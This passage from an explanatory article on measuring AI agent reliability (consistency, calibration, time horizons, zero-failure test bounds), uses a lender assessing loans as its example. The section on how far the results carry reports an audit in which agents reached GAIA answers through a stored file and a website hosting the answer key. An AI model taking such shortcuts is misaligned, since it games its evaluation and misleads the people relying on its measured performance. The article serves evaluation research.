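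The same arithmetic works for the older model in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Its accuracy was 60.3% and its consistency 0.795, which works out to 47 successes, with mixed results on six tasks and 12 or 13 tasks solved every time. The two models differ by only one task in outcome consistency, but GPT-5.5 solved about six more tasks every time. The formula deliberately counts a task that always fails as perfectly consistent, because Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure independent of accuracy. A user who hears that consistency barely improved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 may therefore wrongly conclude that dependable success barely improved too.

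### What changed in 24 months

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, though they don't claim to have isolated the cause. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

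The GPT-5.5 figures on GAIA in the table come from Princeton's *Agent* page for that model and the leaderboard on Princeton's *Benchmark* page. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate. Discrimination is the AUROC of the agent's confidence, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The rewording column shows the share of its accuracy the agent kept with paraphrased instructions.

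| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
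| **τ-bench, 26 tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

GPT-5.5's score of 0.60 on GAIA is low. Assuming five runs per task, two runs of the same task ended differently about a quarter of the time for GPT-5.5 and about a tenth of the time for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Most models handled broken tools and changed data formats well. Surprisingly, rewording the request caused more trouble, even though a paraphrase, unlike a failed tool, takes nothing away from the agent. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost a third of its accuracy on GAIA when the wording changed. The newer models generally did better, but Gemini 3.5 Flash still dropped by 12%, which would matter to a lender whose staff phrase the same request differently.

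The newest models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

In late November 2026, the newest models in the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. It had no results for GPT-6 Astra, the best forecaster on FABench, so these figures may not describe the strongest current agents.

### Calibration improved and discrimination did not

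The confidence levels reported by newer models are closer to their real success rates, and Claude models did especially well. Newer models are also generally better at giving higher confidence to successful runs than to failed ones on τ-bench. This ability has not generally improved on GAIA, where some of the latest models are worse. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash has an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

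Poor discrimination is harder for a user to fix than poor calibration. A lender with enough past cases can correct poor calibration itself. For example, if the agent is right 55% of the time when it claims 90%, the lender can read 90% as 55%. This doesn't change the ranking of the cases, so it can't fix poor discrimination.

Gemini 3.5 Flash fails on far fewer questions than its predecessor did, and the remaining failures may be the hardest to notice. If that explains the decline, it reflects less badly on the model, but users still have no good way to tell which answers to distrust.

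The study's overall predictability score, which is 1 minus the Brier score of the agent's confidence, hides some of this. It rises with accuracy even when the agent's confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. An agent with accuracy $a$ that always states a confidence of $a$ scores $1 - a(1-a)$. At Gemini 3.5 Flash's accuracy on GAIA, that agent would score 0.84, while Gemini itself scored 0.80. Among the 15 GAIA results that Princeton lists, only two models, one of them GPT-5.5, clearly beat a constant confidence equal to their accuracy. A third ties, and the other 12 do worse.

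For most of these models, replacing the stated confidence with the average success rate would have improved the Brier score but lost any ranking information the confidence contained. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents because the success rate must be known in advance, though a lender that has tested its agent does know it.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence level

All of these results depend on asking the agent for its confidence after it had finished. This takes little extra computation, works with any model, and lets the agent draw on its record of failed searches and contradictory documents. But if the agent has misread a borrower's income, it will probably use the wrong figure when it judges its own report.

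Users can also ask an agent before it starts whether it expects to succeed, which researchers call capability self-assessment. This is useful for choosing between agents or deciding whether to start, though the agent has only the task description to judge from. The study didn't test this, but it found that confidence after the run became somewhat less informative on harder GAIA questions.

A second method is to run the agent several times and count how often the answers agree. If four of five runs predict default, the confidence is 80%. Five runs cost five times as much as one, and agreement measures consistency, not accuracy. In Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, this older model solved 20.5% of the tasks with an outcome consistency of 0.76, so it mostly failed the same tasks each time. On a yes-or-no question, an agent like that would give the same wrong answer every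 time and appear certain. Asking the model how confident it was would not have helped either, because its stated confidence was off by 67 percentage points on average and tended to be higher when it failed (an AUROC of 0.41).

The third method uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the final answer is "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" can serve as the forecast. This method needs no extra runs, but some suppliers don't reveal the probabilities. If an agent writes out its reasoning first, the probability reflects how well the answer fits that reasoning, but not how easily the agent could have written different reasoning. For example, once the agent has written that a borrower can't pay, it is almost certain to answer "yes" when asked whether the borrower will default. For long answers, the probabilities also mix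 doubt about facts with doubt about phrasing, because the model divides probability between equivalent wordings such as "the firm closed" and "the company shut down".

The last method trains a probe, a small statistical model that takes the language model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and predicts whether the answer is right. A probe can pick up information that is missing from the model's written output. The method requires access to these activations, which customers of closed models don't have, and past answers marked right or wrong. A lender would have to wait for loans to mature before it could train a probe on its own forecasts.

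The low discrimination on GAIA is therefore evidence about the confidence agents state when asked. Another method might separate the same successes and failures better.

### Would enough capability make this unnecessary?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy, even as models become more capable. They accept that a model that is always right would also be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim full confidence every time, but they say current models are far from that on realistic tasks. Harder benchmarks will also keep appearing. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. If one always fails on the same identifiable tasks, its user can route those tasks elsewhere, which is impossible if the failing tasks change from run to run.

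An agent with average accuracy $a$ has an outcome consistency of at least $(2a-1)^2$, the value when it is equally likely to succeed on every task. At 60% accuracy this minimum is 0.04, so accuracy guarantees almost no consistency. The minimum rises to 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. The objection therefore becomes a good one somewhere above 95% accuracy, and none of the 15 models came close to that on either benchmark.

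Discrimination, measured here by AUROC, is how well an agent's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash have similar accuracy on GAIA, 76% and 79%, but their AUROCs are 0.72 and 0.57. Someone who chose between them on accuracy would pick Flash, whose confidence is a worse guide to which of its answers are right. Even if an agent were 99% accurate, a lender using it for 100 predictions would want to know which one was wrong.

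Still, the objection is stronger than the headline about small reliability gains suggests. GPT-5.5 solved about six more τ-bench tasks on every attempt than GPT-5.2 did, and that improvement came with greater capability. Users need separate metrics to see what accuracy leaves out, but they should read them alongside accuracy or use pass^k, which combines accuracy and consistency.

A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool is less useful if it produces the same ideas each time. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and tell users to drop or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose. An agent that searches for evidence is a mixed case, because the lender might welcome five different searches as long as they lead to the same verdict.

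### How far the results carry

The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so each task accounts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results, and Rabanser and colleagues warn that another scaffold could produce a different profile. The safety scores come from a language model, which may be an unreliable judge. Setting the temperature to zero probably makes the agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

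An audit also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers in a file stored with the task, and that in many cases they had gone straight to a website that hosts the answer key. Princeton closed these routes before publishing the final results.

Neither benchmark tests forecasting. GAIA questions have answers that can be looked up, so a confident and careful agent can be right nearly every time. An agent that predicts defaults will sometimes be wrong however careful it is, because defaults depend partly on chance. The results are therefore better evidence about the agent's clerical work for the lender, such as opening the right file and reading it correctly, than about its forecasts.

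The scores are also not a guarantee. In engineering, reliability means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues explain that this requires a definition of failure, a known mix of demands and a fixed range of operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents have none of the three. A lender that uses an agent for one kind of loan can supply all three, but it would have to repeat the tests on its own loan files.

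## How does reliability change over a long task?

To assess one loan, an agent may need 20 steps, such as opening the file, reading the income figure and searching a credit register. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and the steps are independent, all 20 succeed about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). At 95% per step, the figure is about 36%. This is the same arithmetic as pass^k, with steps in place of repeated runs. It assumes that steps fail independently and that one failed step ruins the task, but these assumptions often don't hold for agents.

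### When steps depend on each other

An agent that has misunderstood a loan file will probably get several steps wrong, and one that has understood it will probably get most of them right. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their outcomes, Lin and colleagues give the chance that both succeed as

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

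Suppose the agent reads the income correctly 90% of the time and calculates the repayments correctly 90% of the time. If the steps are independent, both succeed 81% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 85.5%, and with a correlation of 1 it is 90%.

An agent can state accurate confidence in each step of a task and still misjudge the whole task, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin example. Suppose a task has two steps that depend on the same fair toss. If both steps succeed only on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the task never succeeds. Each step succeeds half the time in both cases, so an agent that states 50% confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. But multiplying the two figures gives 25%, which is wrong in both cases.

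The possible range of success rates for the whole task widens as the number of steps grows. If each of twenty steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task could succeed in anywhere from 0% of runs, when every run contains exactly one failure, to 95%, when the failures always fall in the same runs. At 99% per step, the range is 80% to 99%, so the 82% from multiplying the steps' success rates together is close to the worst case.

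There is a multiplication that is always exact. It uses the chance that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did:

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t)$$

Here $R$ is the chance that all $T$ steps succeed, and $\lambda_t$ is the hazard, the chance of failing at step $t$ after every earlier step has succeeded. In the coin example, the second step's chance of success after a successful first step is either 1 or 0, so the product is correctly ½ or 0. But only runs that haven't yet failed provide evidence about later hazards. If the lender tests 100 runs and the hazard is 5% at every step, only about 38 runs will reach step 20 without a failure.

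Lin and colleagues measured the effect of dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a chore. They counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen a built-in expert planner's plan for finishing the chore from there. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that all 20 would be correct 49% of the time, but they were all correct 62% of the time. Over 50 steps, the predicted rate was 14% and the actual rate was 27%.

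Multiplying the agent's own confidence figures can instead give an estimate that is too high. If an agent reports 99% confidence in each step but succeeds 95% of the time, this method gives it an 82% chance of completing 20 independent steps, when the real chance is 36%. In another experiment by Lin and colleagues, one model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Depending on the test condition, its confidence was off by 16 to 20 percentage points for single questions, and the product of its confidence figures was off by 36 to 53 points for whole chains.

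### Retries and recovery

So far, a single failed step has counted as a failed task, but agents can retry a search or correct a figure. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 95% of the time, and the agent retries once whenever it detects a failure. If it detects every failure, its chance of completing 20 independent steps rises from 36% to 95%. If it detects half of them, the chance is 59%. The benefit of retrying therefore depends on how well the agent detects its own errors. It will usually detect that a search has crashed, but it may miss a misread income figure because the wrong number can look as plausible as the right one.

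Recovery also takes time. In the ALFWorld runs where Qwen made an error, it regained its earlier progress, measured by the length of the remaining plan, about 60% of the time, but only 10% of these runs succeeded. Llama-3.1-8B, another small open-weight model, had similar results (63% and 8%). Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the agents used so many steps undoing the damage that they had too few left to finish. Their totals imply that Qwen succeeded in about 78% of the runs without an error. Harder chores probably cause both more errors and more failures, so the errors may not account for the whole difference.

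Qwen made its first error about a third of the way through the run, and Llama about a fifth of the way through. Stated confidence in the wrong action was about 85% for both models.

### Does the agent notice that a run is going wrong?

At each step, an agent can also estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed. A run's sequence of actions and observations is called its trajectory. Lin and colleagues call the estimates calibrated at the trajectory level if they match the success rate at each step number separately. For example, about 70% of runs that have an estimate of 70% at step 10 should succeed.

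They tested this on ALFWorld and on 300 questions from HotpotQA. For each HotpotQA question, the agent had at most six steps to combine facts from several documents and answer. The table gives the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| Task and model | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.10 | +0.29 |
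| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models became more overconfident as the run went on. Qwen2.5-32B went from underconfident to overconfident, but pooling all the steps into a single calibration error of 0.125 hid this change. Recalibrating the pooled estimates cut the error to 0.028, which looks nearly perfect, but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A lender that relied on the pooled figure would trust the agent too much late in the run, when it is most overconfident.

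Lin and colleagues also compared the agents' estimates with a baseline that uses only the step number. On ALFWorld, the baseline was much better at separating successful runs from failed ones. Its AUROC was 0.76 on Qwen's runs, where Qwen's own estimates scored 0.53, and 0.77 on Llama's runs, where Llama's scored 0.29, which is worse than chance. The baseline does well because successful runs tend to finish early, so a run that is still going at step 40 will probably fail.

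On HotpotQA, where most runs take about three steps, the step number is a weak predictor. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.59 and the baseline 0.56, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's estimates ranked the runs better than the step number did, but were far worse calibrated. Stated confidence therefore sometimes adds information, but a lender should check on its own files that it predicts better than the step number does. The evidence on long runs comes from two small models in one simulated household, and Gemini's figure for late steps is based on only 13 estimates.

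### METR's time horizons

The number of steps is an awkward measure of a task's length because two agents may divide the same job differently. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses the time a human expert takes to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time. These horizons measure difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

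The current suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each agent on every task several times and fits a logistic curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\log_2(t/h)}}$$

where $t$ is the task length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the slope averaged roughly 0.6 on the original tasks. Each doubling of a task's length therefore multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8, and the 80% horizon was typically about a fifth of the 50% one.

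A model with a 50% success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Testing the constant-hazard model

The slope has no theory behind it, but there is a simple model that predicts the ratio between the two horizons. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, recalls an earlier proposal of his, made in 2025, that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Success then falls with task length as radioactive atoms decay with time:

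$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon $h$ is the half-life. Setting the probability to 80% gives $t = h\log_2(1/0.8)$, or 0.32 of the 50% horizon.

A constant hazard rate fits Claude Opus 4.5's results poorly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its time horizons on METR's original suite as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Given the 50% horizon, a constant hazard rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times the reported figure.

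Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible model from survival analysis, the Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change during a task:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The hazard is constant if $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, with leading models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. Ord dropped the constant-hazard hypothesis because of this result.

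The next table starts from Opus 4.5's 50% horizon and calculates what each model predicts for higher success rates.

| Model | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93 minutes | 4 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve, average slope | 58 minutes | 86 seconds |
| Weibull with k = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 15 seconds |
| METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 | 27 minutes | none |

Even the Weibull prediction is too long. A $k$ of about 0.48 would match the 27 minutes, so Ord had expected a low value. Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was instead close to those for other AI models. This puzzles Ord, who suspects noise in the data.

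The 27 minutes may be too low, since METR reads it off the fitted curve. In a March analysis of its method, METR (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR counted every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

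Fitting other reasonable curves cuts recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both adjustments applied in full to Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon would be about 188 minutes and its 80% horizon about 54 minutes, a ratio of 0.29, which is close to the 0.32 that a constant hazard predicts. One model's results therefore can't refute a constant hazard. Hamilton's finding across many models is better evidence against it, though failures on easy tasks could also push his estimates of $k$ down.

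A falling hazard also doesn't prove that an agent becomes more dependable as it works. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, so the hazard estimate comes from comparing short tasks with long ones, not from records of when an agent went wrong. A mix of tasks that an agent nearly always completes and tasks that it nearly always fails would produce a similar curve, and GPT-5's results look partly like such a mix.

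### Why nobody can read off a 99% horizon

A lender that wants an agent to handle its files correctly 99 times in 100 needs the last column of the table, where the predictions range from 15 seconds to 4 minutes. In Ord's comparison, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, yet Hamilton found that the two fit the existing data about equally well. Their predictions are similar near the middle, where there are many results, but diverge where failures are rare.

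In a January post, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the whole current suite contains. The tasks would need to be diverse because a set of similar tasks could miss the kind that an agent fails at in real use.

Measuring a 99% horizon would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% had wrong answer keys, a perfect agent would score 98% at every length, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. Many tasks would also have to be very short, and METR says short tasks are harder to design and to time reliably with people. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at a similar rate to the other two, but the lender can't get a starting value from a growth rate.

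### Horizons and real work in late 2026

Even the 50% horizon has become hard to measure for the strongest models. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate from about 12 hours to 7. Estimates also depend on which task suite is used. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Opus 4.5.

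In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. By mid-August it had added no newer model. In its 5 November report on Anthropic, METR estimates that the company's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That estimate doesn't measure how often an agent fails on a long task.

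Some evidence from real work became available in the autumn. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview has an 80% success rate on 4-hour tasks. In the companies' own work, agents had the same success rate on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and broken tools.

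The two kinds of figure measure time differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that someone who knows the work might be up to ten times faster. That could account for much of the gap. The same problem would arise if the lender timed its loan officers. A file that takes an experienced officer 10 minutes might take a newcomer an hour, so the agent's apparent horizon would depend on which officer was timed.

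## How many tests does it take to show that errors are rare?

The lender might want to know that an agent misreads fewer than 1% of loan files before relying on it to read them. The lender can test the agent on old files that a person has already checked, and count the errors. Finding no errors in 50 files would be weak evidence, because an agent that misreads 2% of files would make no errors in 50 files more than a third of the time.

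### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the agent's true error rate is $p$ and the tests are independent. The chance of $n$ tests without an error is $(1-p)^n$. To claim at 95% confidence that the error rate is below $p$, the lender needs enough tests that an agent with a rate of $p$ or higher would pass them all at most 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

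For an error rate of 1% this gives 298.1, so the lender needs 299 tests. When $p$ is small, the required number is close to $3/p$, so ruling out an error rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

If one test shows an error, the lender has to add the chance of exactly one error, so the condition becomes $(1-p)^n + np(1-p)^{n-1} \le 0.05$.

| Error rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
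|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A lender that ran 299 tests and found one error could claim only that the error rate is below about 1.6%. Even an agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the target, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 299 tests.

The zero-failure bound suits clerical work, where a perfect run is realistic. It's little use for the forecasts themselves, since even the best forecaster would average ten errors on the lender's 100 loans. For forecasts, the lender has to estimate an error rate, which takes more data. According to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), estimating a rate to within 20% of its value at 95% confidence requires observing (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 failures. Since 2.5% of Forecaster B's low-risk loans default, the lender would need about 3,840 of them to see 96 defaults.

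### Targets that testing can't reach

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure bound, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the fleet could show an injury rate no higher than the human one after about two months without an injury.

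Aviation has far stricter targets. Rabanser and colleagues compare the way people evaluate agents with the target set by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains where the number came from. In the 1960s, British officials working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to faulty systems. They later assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and divided the allowed rate of system-caused accidents equally among them, so the target applies to each kind of failure separately. To show by testing that one kind of failure meets the target, 1,000 aircraft would have to fly around the clock for 342 years without that failure.

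Butler and Finelli made this argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, then on average one copy would run for over a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would run for 114 years before the first failure. Fixing bugs along the way doesn't help enough. They extrapolated from an earlier debugging experiment that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs from one program to reach that failure rate, and that the last bug would take about 340,000 years to show up.

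Common bugs show up early, which leaves the rare ones. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. The paper also gives a rule of thumb that an observer who knows only that a system has run for $t$ hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of lasting another $t$ hours. By the same reasoning, a lender whose agent has read 299 files correctly has about an even chance of seeing an error in the next 299.

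The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical. It relies instead on a disciplined development process, on designs in which no single failure causes a catastrophe, and on analysis of how failures could combine. A calculated failure probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

Agent benchmarks are much smaller. A perfect score on GAIA's 165 questions would support a claim that the error rate is below 1.8%, and a perfect score on the 26 clean airline tasks in τ-bench would support a claim that it is below 10.9%. These claims would apply only to tasks drawn from the same source as the benchmark. But a lender doesn't need aviation's level of reliability, and checking 2,995 files is feasible.

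### Correlated failures and effective sample size

All of these figures assume that the tests are independent. Running each of 26 tasks five times produces 130 results, but they are worth less than 130 separate tasks, because an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again. If the results come in groups of $m$ and any two results in a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ results is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

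$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.6, roughly what GPT-5.5's results on those tasks imply, the 130 runs are worth about 38 independent tests.

Loans made in the same year form one large group, because a recession affects all of them. In a group that large, even a small correlation between the agent's errors greatly reduces the evidence the loans provide. If the errors on any two loans have a correlation of 0.01, then 1,000 loans provide as much evidence as 91 independent ones, and no number of loans from that year can provide more evidence than 100 independent ones.

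A recession can also be missing from the test. Suppose the agent approves only the safest borrowers, of whom 0.2% default in an ordinary year and 10% in a recession. If one year in ten is a recession, the long-run error rate is 1.18%, above a 1% target. Yet in an ordinary year the agent would pass the 299-loan test 55% of the time, and testing more loans from the same year would not reveal the problem. The lender needs data from more years. By the zero-failure bound, it would need 29 independent years without a recession to claim that recessions occur in fewer than one year in ten.

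### Late results, wrong records and new models

A one-year loan takes a year to produce a result. A lender that makes 100 such loans a year needs three years to make 299 and another year for the last to mature. A backtest on old loans is faster, but the agent may find out what happened to them.

By the time the results arrive, the supplier will probably have replaced the model. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a similar problem with bug fixes. A fix can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except by running the software for a long time afterwards without a failure. A new language model changes far more than a bug fix does, so it's hard to say how far the old results apply to it.

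The lender's records will also contain mistakes. If the agent is wrong on a share $p$ of yes-or-no cases, the records are wrong on a share $e$, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, the measured error rate is $p + e - 2pe$. An agent that errs on 0.1% of cases will appear to err on 0.6% if 0.5% of the records are wrong. With records that inaccurate, even a perfect agent would fail the 299-case test 78% of the time. Wrong records can also hide errors. If the person who prepared the answer key misread the same smudged income figure as the agent, the test counts the agent's wrong answer as correct.

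### Checking the results as they arrive

A lender that has to wait years for results will want to check them as they arrive. With an ordinary test, doing so raises the risk of a false pass. Suppose the lender plans 299 tests, finds one error, and carries on to 473, the number in the table for one error. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 1% has a 5.0% chance of passing with no errors in the first 299 tests, and a 2.6% chance of passing with one error in those tests and none in the next 174. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, and every further extension would add to it.

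Statisticians avoid this problem with e-values, which measure evidence as winnings from a series of bets. The lender starts with an imaginary $1 and bets before each test that the agent will be right, at odds that would be fair if the agent's error rate were exactly the target α. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, writes the wealth after test $j$ as

$$W_j = W_{j-1}\,\bigl(1 + \kappa_j(\alpha - r_j)\bigr)$$

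where $r_j$ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and $\kappa_j$ sets the size of the bet. The lender can change $\kappa_j$ from test to test, as long as it chooses the value before seeing the result.

If the true error rate is α or higher, none of these bets has a positive expected gain, so the lender's expected wealth never rises above $1. The chance of ever reaching $1/δ is then at most δ (Ville's inequality). To see why, suppose the lender stops as soon as it has $20. Its average wealth still can't exceed $1, so it can reach $20 at most one time in 20. If the lender passes the agent only when its wealth reaches $20, it therefore has at most a 5% chance of passing an agent with an error rate of α or higher, no matter how often it checks the results.

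The zero-failure test is the version of this game in which the lender bets everything each time. If the target is 1%, every correct answer multiplies the lender's wealth by 1/0.99. The lender reaches $20 after 299 correct answers, but a single error leaves it with nothing. With $\kappa = 0.5$, the largest bet that Kotte allows, a correct answer multiplies wealth by 1.005 and an error multiplies it by 0.505. A perfect agent then needs 601 tests instead of 299, but each error adds only about 137 correct answers to the number required. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would need about 700 tests on average with this bet, but would fail the 299-case test about a quarter of the time.

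Kotte tried the betting test on language models that extracted information, answered questions and classified text. For each combination of model, dataset, confidence score and risk target, the test had to certify that answers above some confidence level met the target. Of 716 combinations, it certified 80 at strict targets. A standard bound that ignores how much the errors vary certified 51, and one that accounts for this variation certified 72. Many of the other combinations had error rates well above the target, so a better test would not have certified them. Kotte tested single outputs, not agents that work over many steps, but the test requires only a result for each case, so a lender could use it to score whole runs of an agent.

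A borrower can default in the third month, but the lender learns only at the end of the term that a loan has been repaid. If the agent predicts default, its correct predictions are confirmed early and its errors appear late, so a lender that settled each bet as soon as the result came in could pass a bad agent. The lender should settle the bets in the order it made the loans. Betting also doesn't help if the test period had no recession, since the wealth can grow quickly in good years without any evidence about bad ones.

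### What earlier evidence and redundancy can add

The lender rarely starts from complete ignorance. Littlewood and Strigini show how to combine earlier evidence with a test. In the simplest version of their formula, the chance that a system survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

$$\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}$$

where $b$ represents the observer's earlier confidence. It has the same effect as $b$ extra hours of testing without a failure. If the lender could justify treating its experience with the previous model as worth 100 perfect tests, it would need about 200 new ones instead of 299.

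A large $b$ is hard to justify. A supplier might say that its last five products all met their targets. If every product has the same unknown chance of success, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, $(n+1)/(n+2)$, gives the sixth an 86% chance of meeting its target. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety, describes how its author and colleagues reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem to include confidence gained before the cars are on the road. The author considers this more realistic but still finds strong claims hard to prove, because the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

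A lender can reduce errors by taking a majority vote among several agents, but the reduction depends on how often they fail on the same files. Suppose three agents each misread a fraction $p$ = 1% of files. The vote is wrong when at least two of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$, or about 0.03% of the time. If they always fail on the same files, the vote is wrong 1% of the time, as often as a single agent.

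Separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who work separately will make mistakes in the same places. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still reports clear evidence that using different versions brings some improvement over using one.

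Agents that rely on the same language model, or search the same web pages, have more in common than those programs did. Their forecasts also lack the same information, and voting can't supply it. To show that voting cuts misread files to 0.03%, the lender would have to test the combined vote on about 10,000 files and find no errors.

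## What can conformal prediction and risk control guarantee?

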